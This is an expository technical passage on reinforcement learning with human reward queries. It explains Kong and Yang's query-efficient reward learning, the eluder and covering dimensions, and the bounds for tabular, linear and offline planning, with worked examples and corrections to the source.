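The difficulty with ReLU units already appears in a small variation on an example by Russo and Van Roy. Suppose that at most one of n pairs is good, and the teacher says "good" with probability 0.8 at that pair and 0.2 at all the others. Until the learner has asked about a pair, that pair may be the good one, so the eluder dimension is n for any α below 0.6. Yet this class is trivial by the usual standards of machine learning. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which governs how many random examples it takes to train a classifier, is 1, and a classifier that calls every pair bad is wrong on at most one of the n pairs, though that pair could contain the state the agent should have been heading for.

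### Covering numbers and dim(F)

The eluder dimension measures how many pairs the learner has to ask about. The teacher's answers are also noisy, and if F contains very many functions, a wrong one may fit the teacher's mistakes by luck. The covering number M(α), which measures this risk, is the size of the smallest set of functions such that every function in F is within α of some member of the set at every pair. For a lookup table over m pairs, rounding each entry to one of about 1/(2α) values is enough, so M(α) is about (1/(2α))^m. With two entries and α = 0.05, M(α) is about 100.

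Kong and Yang divide both measures by log(1/α) and let α go to zero:

dim_E(F) = limsup dim_E(F, α)/log(1/α),

dim_K(F) = limsup log M(α)/log(1/α).

The second is called the Kolmogorov dimension, and dim(F) is the larger of the two. The table gives the results for the classes above, omitting constants for the linear and logistic models.

| Reward class | Eluder dimension at scale α | log M(α) | dim(F) |
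|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, m pairs | m | m log(1/α) | m |
| Linear, d features | d log(1/α) | d log(1/α) | d |
| Logistic, d features | r²d log(r/α) | d log(1/α) | r²d |
| At most one good pair among n | n | log(n + 1) | 0 |

The zero in the last row shows a flaw in the definition. A class with finitely many functions has a finite eluder dimension and a finite covering number at every scale, so dividing either by log(1/α) gives zero in the limit as α approaches 0. Kong and Yang's formula would then imply that the learner could find the one good pair among n without any reward queries. However, their proof uses the eluder dimension and the covering number at particular small values of α, not the limits. It works if dim(F) is any number D such that both quantities are at most D log(1/α) at those values, and dim(F) has that meaning in the rest of this section.

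### The algorithm

The learner receives the pool, the margin Δ and the permitted failure probability δ. (Kong and Yang also describe an extension for an unknown margin.) It sets the number of queries N in advance, using the formula from the theorem below, and starts with an empty list Z_0. It then chooses N pairs one after another. Before the k-th choice, it computes a bonus for every pair z in the pool:

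b_k(z) = max |f(z) − f′(z)|, over all f, f′ in F with ‖f − f′‖_{Z_{k−1}} ≤ β.

The bonus is the largest disagreement at z between two candidates that nearly agree on the pairs already chosen. A large bonus means that the answers about those pairs may not determine the value at z, whatever they turn out to be. The tolerance β has order √(log(1/δ) + dim(F) log N), which is roughly how far noise in the answers can move the learner's estimate from the truth.

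The learner adds the pair with the largest bonus to the list and repeats. It may choose the same pair many times, and each time counts separately in ‖f − f′‖. Kong and Yang write the list as a set, but a set would drop the repetitions. Once the set contained every pair in a small pool, choosing a pair again would no longer shrink the bonuses.

The learner chooses all N pairs before querying the teacher, who labels each pair "good" (1) or "bad" (0). The learner then fits a response model by least squares, picking the function f̃ in F that minimises the sum of (f̃(z) − answer)² over the N pairs.

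Next, the learner rounds f̃ to a function f̂ from a fixed finite set that covers F at scale Δ/2, so f̂ and f̃ differ by at most Δ/2 anywhere. The learner can then return only finitely many reward functions, which simplifies the later analysis of planning. Kong and Yang believe that a more careful analysis could avoid the rounding. Finally, the learner sets the estimated reward r̂(z) to 1 where f̂(z) > 1/2 and to 0 elsewhere.

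The learner chooses the pairs without using the teacher's answers. The bonus depends only on F, β and the earlier choices, so the learner can send all N questions in one batch. Kong and Yang count this as a practical advantage, since many people can answer at the same time. The bonus derives from Russo and Van Roy's algorithms, which keep only the functions close to the current least-squares fit, so each round has to wait for the previous round's answers. Kong and Yang drop that condition and compare any two functions in F, which makes the single batch possible.

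For linear models, if Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the chosen pairs and the limits on the weights don't matter, the bonus is b(z) = β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The same measure of uncertainty guides reward-free exploration in linear MDPs, except that here the sum in Λ is over questions instead of visits. For other classes, the maximum over pairs of functions can be very hard to compute, and the theorem limits only the number of questions, not the computing time.

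### Why every pair in the pool gets the right reward

Kong and Yang's Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated reward r̂(z) equals the true reward r(z) for every z in the pool, after a number of queries of order

(dim(F)² + dim(F) log(1/δ)) · log²(dim(F)) / Δ².

The proof first bounds the error of the fitted model on the pairs that the teacher judged. Let η_i be the difference between the i-th answer and its expected value f*(z_i). Since f̃ fits the answers at least as well as f* does, expanding the squares gives

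‖f̃ − f*‖² ≤ 2 Σ (f̃(z_i) − f*(z_i)) η_i,

where the norm and the sum run over the whole list. For any fixed function f, the sum of (f(z_i) − f*(z_i)) η_i has mean zero. By Hoeffding's inequality, it exceeds ‖f − f*‖ √(ln(1/δ′)/2) with probability at most δ′. The inequality needs independent answers about pairs chosen in advance, and the batch provides exactly that. (Russo and Van Roy need a more elaborate version, because in their setting each choice depends on earlier answers.)

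The learner doesn't know beforehand which function will fit best, so the bound has to hold for all candidates together. If F contains M functions, setting δ′ = δ/M achieves this, and dividing both sides by ‖f̃ − f*‖ leaves

‖f̃ − f*‖² ≤ 2 ln(M/δ).

With δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 37 for a million candidates and about 64 for a trillion. If F is infinite, Kong and Yang apply the argument to a finite set that covers F at scale 1/N, which changes the result only by constants. The bound then has order log(1/δ) + dim(F) log N, and they choose β² to match it. So with high probability, f* and f̃ nearly agree on the list and differ by at most the bonus at any pair in the pool.

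We still need to show that the bonuses become small. If the bonus of a choice z_k exceeded a given α when the learner made it, then two functions differ by more than α at z_k, although their squared differences over all earlier choices sum to at most β². If z_k is α-dependent on some group of earlier choices, the squared differences within that group must sum to more than α², since otherwise the two functions couldn't differ by more than α at z_k. Because the sum over all earlier choices is at most β², z_k is α-dependent on fewer than β²/α² disjoint groups of them.

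Now sort these choices into groups in the order in which the learner made them. Put each one into the first group on which it is not α-dependent, and start a new group if there is none. By construction, every member of a group is α-independent of the members before it, so no group can have more than dim_E(F, α) members. And since no choice is α-dependent on β²/α² groups or more, the sorting never needs more than β²/α² + 1 of them. The number of choices with a bonus above α is therefore at most

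(β²/α² + 1) · dim_E(F, α).

This count limits the sum of all the bonuses. Write d_N for dim_E(F, 1/N) and arrange the bonuses from largest to smallest. The count implies that the j-th largest is at most β√(d_N/(j − d_N)) once j exceeds d_N, unless it is already below 1/N. The first d_N bonuses are at most 1 each because the functions are probabilities. Adding everything up gives

b_1(z_1) + … + b_N(z_N) ≤ 1 + d_N + 2β√(d_N N).

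As the list grows, fewer pairs of functions nearly agree on it, so the bonus of any given pair in the pool never rises. Each greedy choice takes the pair with the largest bonus, so no remaining pair has a larger bonus than any chosen pair had when it was chosen. The largest remaining bonus is therefore at most the average over all N choices, which is about 2β√(d_N/N). When N is a sufficiently large multiple of β²d_N/Δ², this average is at most Δ/2.

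f̃ is within Δ/2 of f* at every pair in the pool, and f̂ is within Δ/2 of f̃, so f̂ is within Δ of f*. By the margin assumption, f*(z) is more than Δ away from 1/2, so f̂(z) lies on the same side of 1/2 as f*(z), and r̂(z) = r(z).

There is a shorter way to finish. If the largest bonus were still above Δ/2 after N choices, then all N choices would have had bonuses above Δ/2, and the count above would apply to them with α = Δ/2. So it is enough to take

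N > (4β²/Δ² + 1) · dim_E(F, Δ/2).

This avoids the sum and gives a better constant.

### Where the square comes from, and why K is absent

One factor of dim(F) in the bound comes from β². With more candidates, noisy answers can pull the fitted model further from the truth, so the learner needs more answers to compensate. The other factor comes from the eluder dimension, which counts the pairs that have to be checked because the others don't determine them. The factor 1/Δ² also appears when the teacher judges a single pair. The product of these factors can be larger than necessary. For a lookup table with m pairs, the bound is of order m²/Δ², but a majority vote at each pair needs only about m ln(m/δ)/(2Δ²) answers in total. Other classes may or may not need the squared dimension.

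The logarithm in the theorem also needs a correction. N appears on both sides of the proof's condition, and solving for it gives log²(dim(F)/Δ) where Kong and Yang have log²(dim(F)). For a fixed margin the difference is a constant, but their formula gives zero queries when dim(F) is 1 and too few when Δ is very small.

This argument does not depend on the pool size K. The learner makes a single fit rather than taking K separate votes that could each be wrong, and the probability that the fit is wrong by chance depends on the number of functions in F. The limit on large bonuses holds for any sequence of pairs, whatever pool they come from. A larger pool gives the learner more pairs to choose from and more bonuses to compute, but it doesn't increase the maximum length of the sequence of surprising pairs, which depends on F.

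The bound does not depend on the policy accuracy ε because the learner recovers the rewards exactly, as it does with a single pair. With H time steps, the learner repeats the procedure for each step's pool, so the total is of order H·dim(F)²/Δ², up to logarithms.

### One rare pair among a thousand

In the linear model with two features, a pool might contain 1,001 pairs, a thousand with the feature vector (1, 0) and one with (0, 1). The model is then a table with two weights between −1 and 1, one for the common pairs and one for the rare pair.

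If the learner picks ten pairs uniformly at random, it misses the rare one with probability 1 − 10/1,001, or about 0.99, and its labels then give no information about the second weight. How much this matters depends on how often the best policy for the task visits the rare pair. In the earlier example with ten states, two actions and ten steps, exploration guaranteed only that a pair appears in the data at least 1/400 as often as any policy visits it, so the best policy might visit a pair in 40% of its episodes even if that pair appears in only one of 1,001 recorded episodes.

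Suppose the learner instead applies the greedy rule to the same pool and has chosen common pairs n₁ times and the rare pair n₂ times. Two functions that differ by x at the common pairs and by y at the rare one nearly agree on the list if n₁x² + n₂y² ≤ β². The bonus is therefore min(1, β/√n₁) for a common pair and min(1, β/√n₂) for the rare one.

Take β = 2, which is enough here for about 93% confidence. At first the condition has no effect, since two functions can differ by 1 at a pair that the learner has chosen up to four times. All the bonuses therefore equal 1, and the pairs are tied. Suppose the learner breaks every tie in favour of the common pairs. After five choices their bonus is 2/√5, or 0.89, while the rare pair's is still 1, so the next five choices all go to the rare pair. After ten choices each kind has been chosen five times, and any other way of breaking the ties gives the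 same split. From then on the two counts never differ by more than one. A learner that picked at random would need about 5,000 draws on average to collect five answers about the rare pair.

The guarantee requires more than ten answers. With Δ = 0.3, the bonuses must fall to 0.15, which takes 178 answers of each kind, or 356 in total. The number would be the same with a million common pairs. It is far more than necessary, because two majority votes reach the same confidence with 19 answers each. Most of the gap arises because the rounding step uses up half the margin, which quadruples the number of answers, and because the tolerance β allows for the errors at both features all falling on one of them, which doubles it again. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting how the number of queries grows than for deciding how many a learner should ask.

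### What the batch costs

Choosing every question in advance can waste queries when early answers would have made later questions unnecessary. Suppose that 1,000 recorded backflips all differ in their rotation, that a flip is good if its rotation exceeds some unknown threshold, and that the teacher is right 80% of the time. A learner that can wait for answers would use binary search, asking about the middle remaining flip and discarding half of the possibilities in each of ten rounds. If it takes the majority of 39 answers per round, the total chance of error is at most 1% by Hoeffding's inequality, so 390 answers are enough.

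A batch can't do this, because two neighbouring thresholds give different rewards to only one flip, and only answers about that flip can tell them apart. The learner doesn't know in advance where the threshold lies, so it has to ask about every flip often enough for the majority answer to be right for the flips just below and just above the threshold. Keeping the total chance of error below 1% takes 15 answers per flip, or 15,000 in all.

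The eluder dimension of this class is 1,000, which reflects the number of answers needed in a single batch rather than the number needed by binary search. Li and colleagues compare it with the star number, a measure from active learning theory. The star number is defined in almost the same way, except that each pair must be independent of all the other pairs in the sequence, not only the earlier ones. For thresholds, the star number is 2, however many flips there are. In classes of this kind, a learner that can go back to the teacher ten times needs over 14,000 fewer answers than one that asks everything at once.

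## From labelled states to a near-optimal policy

Once the learner knows the reward of every pair in the pool, it must still compute a policy, which may visit pairs that the agent never recorded. For those pairs, the learned reward is an extrapolation, or only a guess if the reward class is a lookup table. Kong and Yang address this problem in Theorem 2, which gives the number of episodes the agent needs for the final policy to be ε-optimal. The theorem covers the tabular case, where there are few enough states to list, and linear MDPs with nonnegative features.

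### Two sources of error

Let V^π(r) be the value of a policy π under the true reward r, and V^π(r̂) its value under the learned reward r̂. The loss of the learned policy π̂ splits into three parts:

V^{π*}(r) − V^{π̂}(r) = [V^{π*}(r) − V^{π*}(r̂)] + [V^{π*}(r̂) − V^{π̂}(r̂)] + [V^{π̂}(r̂) − V^{π̂}(r)].

The middle bracket is the planning error, which arises because the agent knows the transitions only approximately. It would be there even if r̂ were perfect. The outer brackets are the reward error, and they are zero if neither policy ever visits a pair with the wrong label.

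### Planning from the exploration data

Kong and Yang's agent explores much like the agent of Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues. In each episode, it follows the policy with the largest expected sum of exploration bonuses. In the tabular case, a state-action pair visited n times gets a bonus of about H/√n + H²S/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

After the teacher has answered, the planner goes through the same history again. For each k, it uses only the data from before episode k to compute the best policy π̂_k for the learned reward plus a bonus of about H/√n. It then picks one of the K policies at random.

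This procedure makes the proof short. The bonus ensures that the planner never underestimates the best achievable value, so the loss of π̂_k is at most the amount by which the planner overestimates the value of π̂_k. Kong and Yang show that this amount is at most a constant times the exploring agent's expected total bonus at the start of episode k. If π̂_k can easily reach poorly known pairs, the exploring agent could have reached them too, so its expected bonus was large.

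It remains to add up the bonuses over all episodes. The first n visits to a pair collect about H(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n), or roughly 2H√n. At each step, K visits spread over SA pairs collect at most about 2H√(SAK), so the H steps together collect 2H²√(SAK). Dividing by K gives an average loss of 2H²√(SA/K), which falls to ε when K is about 4H⁴SA/ε². The smaller part of the bonus adds another term, and the tabular bound is of order

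H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε

episodes, up to logarithms.

The guarantee applies to the average loss over the random choice of policy. The earliest policies are based on almost no data and may be very poor. Since no policy has a negative loss, a user who draws one policy and keeps it has at most a 10% chance of losing more than 10ε.

### Pairs that the agent never visited

In the tabular case, the learned reward r̂ at unvisited pairs does not affect the planner's policies. The bonus of an unvisited pair is at its cap of H, so the planner gives the pair the highest value possible over the remaining steps, whatever r̂ is there. At every recorded pair, r̂ is correct. The planner therefore computes the same policies as it would with the true reward, and the number of episodes does not depend on dim(F), the complexity of the reward class.

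Giving unknown pairs the maximum value draws the final policy towards them, but the policy cannot reach them often. The exploring agent also gave them the maximum value, so it would have visited any that it could reach often.

The leading term grows with S, rather than with S² as in reward-free exploration, because the bonus H/√n only has to cover the error in predicting the optimal value under one reward, fixed before exploration. Kong and Yang call their exploration reward-free, but their tabular guarantee is reward-agnostic, which is easier to achieve.

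*Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu and Braverman, 2020), whose analysis Kong and Yang adapt, studies a setting between a single fixed reward and reward-free exploration. The reward is a weighted sum of d known objectives, and the weights, which may be chosen by an adversary, are revealed only after exploration. The number of episodes grows like S·min(d, S), so a few objectives require little more exploration than a single fixed reward, and S or more require the S² scaling of reward-free exploration.

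Kong and Yang's leading term is a factor of H above the best known rate for reward-agnostic exploration. Their argument only requires the planner to ignore the learned reward at unvisited pairs. Ridel and Cohen plan with a penalty instead of a bonus and compute a single policy from all the data. Combining the teacher's labels with Ridel and Cohen's method should therefore reduce the leading term to H³SA/ε².

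### Hidden states in a linear MDP

The agent can't rely on this trick in a large state space. In a linear MDP, the bonus is proportional to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which can be small at a state-action pair the agent never recorded if it has seen other pairs with similar features. The planner then uses the learned reward at that pair. That reward may be wrong even if the agent knows the transitions there, because the reward class may depend on different features.

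Kong and Yang solve this by assuming that the features φ_j(s, a) and the unknown numbers μ_j(s′) that multiply them are never negative. Let m_j be the sum of μ_j(s′) over all next states s′, and define

ψ_j(s, a) = φ_j(s, a)·m_j and ν_j(s′) = μ_j(s′)/m_j.

The m_j cancel, so the transition probabilities become

P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_j φ_j(s, a) μ_j(s′) = Σ_j ψ_j(s, a) ν_j(s′).

For each pair (s, a), the d numbers ψ_j(s, a) are non-negative and add up to 1, so they are probabilities. The same is true of the numbers ν_j(s′) over all s′ for each j. The environment therefore behaves as if it first draws one of d hidden states, j, with probabilities ψ_j(s, a), and then draws the next state from ν_j. Given j, the second draw does not depend on the pair.

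For the backflip robot, the hidden states might be "tucked in the air", "on its feet" and "fallen over". The exact joint angles would then vary randomly, with a distribution that depends only on the hidden state. This structure is called soft state aggregation. *State Aggregation Learning from Markov Transition Data* (2018) estimated such a model from New York City taxi traffic records.

### How the reward generalises

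Suppose the agent passed through hidden state j in c_j of its recorded episodes. It can't tell which episodes these were, but it doesn't need to, because the hidden states are used only in the proof. Each passage produced an independent draw from ν_j. The teacher judged only a few of the resulting pairs in the pool, but by Theorem 1 the learned reward is correct at all of them.

These c_j pairs therefore work as random tests of the learned reward. Let w_j be the share of pairs reached from hidden state j at which a candidate reward function is wrong. The candidate passes all c_j tests with probability (1 − w_j)^{c_j}, which is at most exp(−c_j w_j). The learner rounds its response model, so it can return only finitely many reward functions, say M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes all the tests satisfies

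w_j ≤ ln(M/δ)/c_j.

With a million candidates and δ = 0.01, a thousand passages limit the error to 1.8%, and ten thousand limit it to 0.18%. The extra passages require more episodes but no additional queries.

The remaining danger is a hidden state that the exploring agent rarely reached but the final policy reaches often. If a policy reaches hidden state j with probability p_j, its reward error at the next step is at most A·Σ_j p_j w_j, where A is the number of actions. Kong and Yang bound the sum by a product of two factors. One measures how poorly the data cover the features that the policy meets, and falls like √(dim(F)d³H⁴/K). The other is of order d·dim(F) and comes from the products c_j w_j, which the test argument keeps bounded however large c_j becomes. Multiplying the two factors by A and setting the result to ε gives the episode bound for the linear case, again up to logarithms:

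A²d⁵dim(F)³H⁴/ε².

The planning error alone would require only d³dim(F)H⁴/ε² episodes. Most of the episodes in the bound are therefore needed for the reward to generalise, which multiplies the number by 2,500 with two actions, d = 5 and dim(F) = 5. The bound is probably pessimistic. If the agent explored every hidden state at least a fixed fraction as often as any policy can reach it, p_j w_j would fall like 1/K, and so would the reward error.

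Assuming non-negative features is a serious restriction. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves that some environments with about n² ordinary linear features need a number of hidden states exponential in n. Negative features let a few dimensions describe transitions that no small set of hidden states can reproduce. Hidden states are still more flexible than groups of observed states. For any M, some environment with M observed states needs only two hidden states but cannot be described with fewer than M groups.

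Kong and Yang also assume that the agent knows the features in advance. Agarwal and colleagues give an algorithm that learns these features during reward-free exploration, but their bound on the number of episodes grows like 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε multiplies it by 1,024.

### Judging actions that the agent never took

The test argument holds only if the actions are random as well as the states. The exploring agent's actions aren't random, because it chooses the one with the largest expected total of bonuses. If it always bends the robot's knees when the robot lands leaning forward, the recorded pairs won't include any such landings with straight legs. The learned reward could be wrong for all of those landings and still pass every test, and the final policy might then choose to keep the legs straight.

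Kong and Yang therefore keep each recorded state but replace the recorded action with one drawn uniformly at random, so that all actions are sampled equally. A policy may still always choose the one action whose reward is wrong, so its error can be A times the average over random actions. This gives the reward error a factor of A, which becomes A² in the number of episodes.

The teacher now has to judge hypothetical actions, such as straightening the legs in a position where no recording shows the robot doing so. This is easy if the reward depends only on the position, as when a person checks whether a flip succeeded. It is harder if the teacher would normally judge an action by watching what follows. The margin assumption must also hold for actions that no sensible policy would take, though many of those may be easy to judge.

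If the agent carried out the random actions, the questions would no longer be hypothetical. But a random action at one step changes the rest of the trajectory, so the agent would probably need separate episodes for each of the H steps.

### Accuracy costs episodes

In both cases the total number of reward queries is still of order H·dim(F)²/Δ², up to logarithmic factors. The table compares three values of ε, each half the previous one, with A = 2, H = 10, dim(F) = 5 and Δ = 0.3. The tabular environment has ten states, and the linear MDP has five features. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the tabular column shows only the leading term.

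| ε (out of a total reward of 10) | Episodes, tabular | Episodes, linear MDP | Reward queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2,800 |
| 0.05 | 8 × 10⁷ | 6.3 × 10¹² | 2,800 |
| 0.025 | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 2,800 |

Each halving of ε quadruples the number of episodes and leaves the number of queries unchanged. (The smaller tabular term adds 2 × 10⁶ episodes in the first row and only doubles with each halving.) If the agent instead receives a reward at every step of the tabular environment, it needs 20 million rewards in the first row and 320 million in the last.

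Once the learner has the exact rewards of the recorded pairs, a more accurate policy requires only better estimates of the transitions and, in the linear case, more tests of the learned reward, both of which come from running the agent. Running more episodes instead of asking for more rewards makes sense in a simulator, where episodes are easy to run and a person's time is scarce, but not in a clinical trial, where every episode means treating another patient. On a physical robot, the linear bound's 1.6 × 10¹² episodes would take about 150,000 years at three seconds each.

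### Several tasks after one exploration

The agent can reuse its trajectories for N tasks without exploring again, though each task needs new queries and a new plan. The guarantee must hold for all N tasks at once, so Kong and Yang replace the failure probability δ with δ/N. The number of episodes therefore depends on N only through logarithms. In the tabular example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, going from one task to 50 raises the leading term by about a third. The reward queries grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks, from 2,800 to 140,000 in the units of the table. With many tasks, the teacher's work may again become the main burden, unless the tasks share something that the learner can exploit.

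Zhang and colleagues point out that running an ordinary algorithm separately for each of N tasks would take N times as many episodes. Data collected for one task may also neglect parts of the environment that matter only for another. They prove that their zero-reward exploration avoids this neglect. If some policy reaches a state at a given step with probability q, their agent tries every action there at least on the order of Kq²/(H²SA) times. Ignoring constants, with S = 10 states, A = 2 actions, H = 10 steps and K = 10 million episodes, that is about 50 times for a state that the best policy reaches in one episode out of ten.

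### Using data that somebody else collected

Sometimes the agent can't explore and must learn from existing trajectories. Kong and Yang's Theorem 3 covers this offline case when the states are few enough to list. The learner selects its queries as before, and the same bound limits their number. The planning differs because the data aren't guaranteed to cover the environment.

Poor coverage can lead a planner to choose bad actions even if every label is right. Suppose the data contain one action that leads to a good landing 80% of the time, recorded 10,000 times, and 100 other actions that do so 10% of the time, recorded once each. About ten of the poor actions will have succeeded on their only try. Their average success rate in the data is 100%, so a planner that picks the action with the highest average will choose one of them over the good action. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline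 RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this effect spurious correlation. The errors would average out if the planner chose actions independently of the data, but it uses the same data to choose, so it favours actions whose success rates are overestimated.

To fix this, they subtract a penalty where online methods add a bonus. With a penalty of 2/√n, and negative values counted as zero, the poor actions in the example drop to 0 and the good one drops only to about 0.78. Kong and Yang subtract a penalty of order H√S/√(n + 1). At a pair with no visits, this penalty is large enough to push the value to zero, so a wrong reward there does no harm. In the online tabular case, unvisited pairs instead get the highest possible value, and the learned reward at those pairs again has no effect.

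To see what the penalty achieves, let ι_h(s, a) be the amount by which the planner underestimates the pair (s, a) at step h. The loss of the learned policy is at most

E_{π*}[Σ_h ι_h(s_h, a_h)] − E_{π̂}[Σ_h ι_h(s_h, a_h)].

The second term is the dangerous one, since the learned policy seeks out overrated pairs, where ι is negative. The penalty ensures that the planner, with high probability, overrates no pair, so the second term can only reduce the loss. What is left is the first term, which involves only the pairs that the optimal policy visits. Up to constants and logarithms, Theorem 3 bounds the loss by

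H√S · E_{π*}[ Σ_h 1/√(N_h(s_h, a_h) + 1) ],

where N_h(s, a) is the number of times that the data contain the pair (s, a) at step h.

With ten states and ten steps, if the data contain every pair on the optimal policy's path n times, the bound is about 316/√n. Because the loss can't be more than 10, the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 1,000. It falls to 0.32 when n is a million. If the optimal policy always passes through a pair that the data lack, that pair alone contributes about 32 to the bound, more than the maximum loss, so there is no guarantee. More reward queries would not help, because the teacher can supply the missing reward but not the missing transitions.

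The data must meet one condition, which Jin, Yang and Wang call compliance. Each recorded next state must be drawn from the environment's transition probabilities, given the state, the action and everything recorded earlier. The data collector may choose actions in any way, even adversarially. But if an operator deleted every episode in which the robot fell, the remaining data would make risky actions look safe, and the theorem would no longer apply.

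The survey *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as a move from all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage. A planner with a penalty can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the optimal policy isn't among them. When the same data are used for several tasks, though, single-policy coverage is less useful than the coverage from deliberate exploration, since recordings of backflips may cover the best policy for one task and miss the best policy for the next.

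Kong and Yang's learner chooses queries with the aim of learning the correct reward at every pair in the pool, including those that only poor policies visit, so it doesn't use this weaker requirement. *OPRIDE* (2026) presents an offline method that asks the teacher to compare pairs of recorded trajectories, chosen so that the learner depends less on an accurate reward in regions with low returns. The method has theoretical guarantees, and in experiments it needed significantly fewer queries than earlier methods.

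## When the number of queries stays constant and when it grows

Kong and Yang prove the same limit on reward queries for online and offline data, of order H·dim(F)²/Δ² up to logarithms. Neither the number of episodes K nor the accuracy ε appears in it, because of four premises:

- The reward class F contains the true response model f*.
- F has a finite dimension, dim(F).
- At every state-action pair, the teacher's probability of saying "good" differs from 1/2 by more than a fixed margin Δ.
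- The teacher's answers are independent of each other.

If one of these premises fails, the number of queries may grow with the size of the pool or the required accuracy, and in some cases no number of queries is enough. The margin premise is the most likely to fail.

### A margin at every state

In a linear or logistic model, the probability f(z) changes continuously with the features of the pair z. If a robot can produce every rotation between a failed flip and a perfect one, the teacher's probability of saying "good" passes through 1/2, so some flips violate the margin however small Δ is. The margin assumption can hold only if the environment contains no flips in a band around the boundary. This is plausible if the states are few or fall into separate clusters, such as "on its feet" and "on its back".

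Theorem 1 uses the margin only at the recorded pairs, so a finite pool has a positive smallest margin unless f* is exactly 1/2 at some pair. This smallest margin shrinks as the pool grows. If the values of f* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smallest margin among K pairs is about 1/(2K) on average. For a pool of 1,000 pairs that is 0.0005, so 1/Δ² is four million.

The learner also doesn't know the smallest margin in its pool. Kong and Yang get round this by guessing. The learner starts with the guess Δ′ = 1/2, asks as many questions as that guess requires, and fits the response model f̃. It then checks whether |f̃(z) − 1/2| > Δ′/2 at every pair in the pool. If so, it stops, and otherwise it halves Δ′ and starts again. (This follows their text. Their pseudocode has the test the wrong way round and rejects a fit as soon as one pair passes.)

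The test is safe even if the guess Δ′ is wrong. Whatever the true margin, the number of questions guarantees that f̃ is within Δ′/2 of f* at every pair in the pool, so f̃ and f* lie on the same side of 1/2 at any pair that passes. The search ends, at the latest, once Δ′ is no larger than the true margin. At that point f* is more than Δ′ away from 1/2 everywhere in the pool, so f̃ is more than Δ′/2 away and every pair passes.

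Kong and Yang allow for an extra factor of log(1/Δ), but the search needs fewer queries than that. Each guess uses four times as many queries as the one before, so the last guess accounts for most of the total. Since the last guess is larger than Δ/2, the whole search takes at most 16/3 times as many queries as a learner would need if it knew Δ, apart from a small increase for dividing δ among the guesses. The learner no longer needs to know the margin, but a margin must still exist. A single pair with f*(z) = 0.501 can keep the search going until Δ′ is below 0.001 and 1/Δ′² is above a million.

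### Allowing some borderline states

Kong and Yang also consider a weaker condition, known as low noise or Tsybakov noise, which permits borderline pairs but limits how often the agent can meet them. Under any policy and at any step, the chance of meeting a pair with f* within t of 1/2 must be less than c·t^α for every t > 0, where c and α are constants and α is at most 1. A larger α means fewer pairs close to 1/2.

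The learner runs the same algorithm with Δ = (cK)^(−1/α). The chance of meeting a pair within Δ of 1/2 is then below cΔ^α = 1/K, so K episodes contain only a handful of such pairs at each step, and the learner gets all the other labels right. However, Δ now depends on K, and the number of queries becomes

H·dim(F)²/Δ² = H·dim(F)²·(cK)^(2/α).

Because K grows like 1/ε², the number of queries grows like ε^(−4/α), which is 1/ε⁴ in the best case (α = 1). Labelling every recorded step once takes only HK labels, which grows like 1/ε². Kong and Yang say this result gives similar numbers of queries and episodes, but the query bound has lost both of its advantages, because it now depends on ε and, through K, on the size of the environment.

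In the tabular case, the learner can avoid some of this growth. It can mislabel borderline pairs because no policy visits them often. If it labels only the pairs outside the margin correctly, the wrong labels reduce total reward by at most about 2HcΔ^α. Setting this bound to ε/2 gives Δ = (ε/(4cH))^(1/α), and the number of queries then grows like ε^(−2/α).

If H = 10, dim(F) = 5, c = 2, α = 1, ε = 0.1 and there are 20 million episodes, then ignoring constants and logarithms, Kong and Yang's choice of Δ leads to 4 × 10¹⁷ queries, and the larger Δ leads to 1.6 × 10⁸. The agent has recorded only 2 × 10⁸ steps, so even the larger Δ saves little compared with labelling every step.

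The low-noise condition is also stricter than it looks, because it covers policies that aim for borderline pairs. If the environment has no randomness, some policy reaches any reachable pair with certainty. A pair at distance t from 1/2 must then satisfy c·t^α > 1, so t must exceed a fixed margin of c^(−1/α). The condition is weaker than a fixed margin only to the extent that randomness prevents the agent from reliably reaching borderline states.

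Another option is to let the learner decline to answer. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) lets a classifier abstain on uncertain cases for a controlled penalty. This reduces the number of labels exponentially without any low-noise assumption, and an extension aims for a constant number. In reward learning, abstaining could mean giving a borderline pair a reward of 1/2. This makes sense if the teacher's answers are split because the flip is mediocre, but not if the flip is excellent and hard to see.

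### Graded rewards

Kong and Yang extend their method to teachers who use more than two grades, with rewards 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The teacher picks one of these levels, f*(z) is the average pick, and the true reward is the level closest to that average. With n = 2, the levels could stand for "bad", "average" and "good". If the teacher calls a flip bad half the time and good the other half, the flip's true reward is "average", even though the teacher never picks that level.

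The margin Δ is now the distance from f*(z) to the nearest boundary between two levels. Kong and Yang state the same query bound as for two levels, but Δ must shrink as n grows. Neighbouring boundaries are 1/n apart, so f*(z) is at most 1/(2n) from the nearest one, and 1/Δ² is above 4n². With eleven levels (n = 10), 1/Δ² is above 400, compared with about 11 for a binary reward with a margin of 0.3.

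A real-valued reward is the limit of finer and finer levels. For the total over H steps to be accurate to ε, the reward at each step must be accurate to about ε/H, so n must be of order H/ε, and the number of queries again grows like 1/ε². A different algorithm wouldn't help in general. The average of N noisy answers has an error of about 1/√N, and any method needs on the order of 1/t² tosses to tell whether a coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + t or 1/2 − t. REGIME, which learns real-valued rewards by comparing trajectories, also needs a number of queries that grows like 1/ε².

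The number of queries grows when the answers are both noisy and on a continuous scale. If the teacher reported exact numbers, d well-chosen answers would determine a linear reward with d features. If the answers are noisy but the levels are few and well separated, the learner can remove the remaining error by rounding to the nearest level, which is how Kong and Yang avoid the 1/ε² growth.

### One good state among many

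A reward class with few members can also require many queries if its dimension is high. Suppose exactly one of m states is good. The class then has only m members, one for each state that could be the good one, and identifying the right member takes log₂ m bits, or about 10 for m = 1,000.

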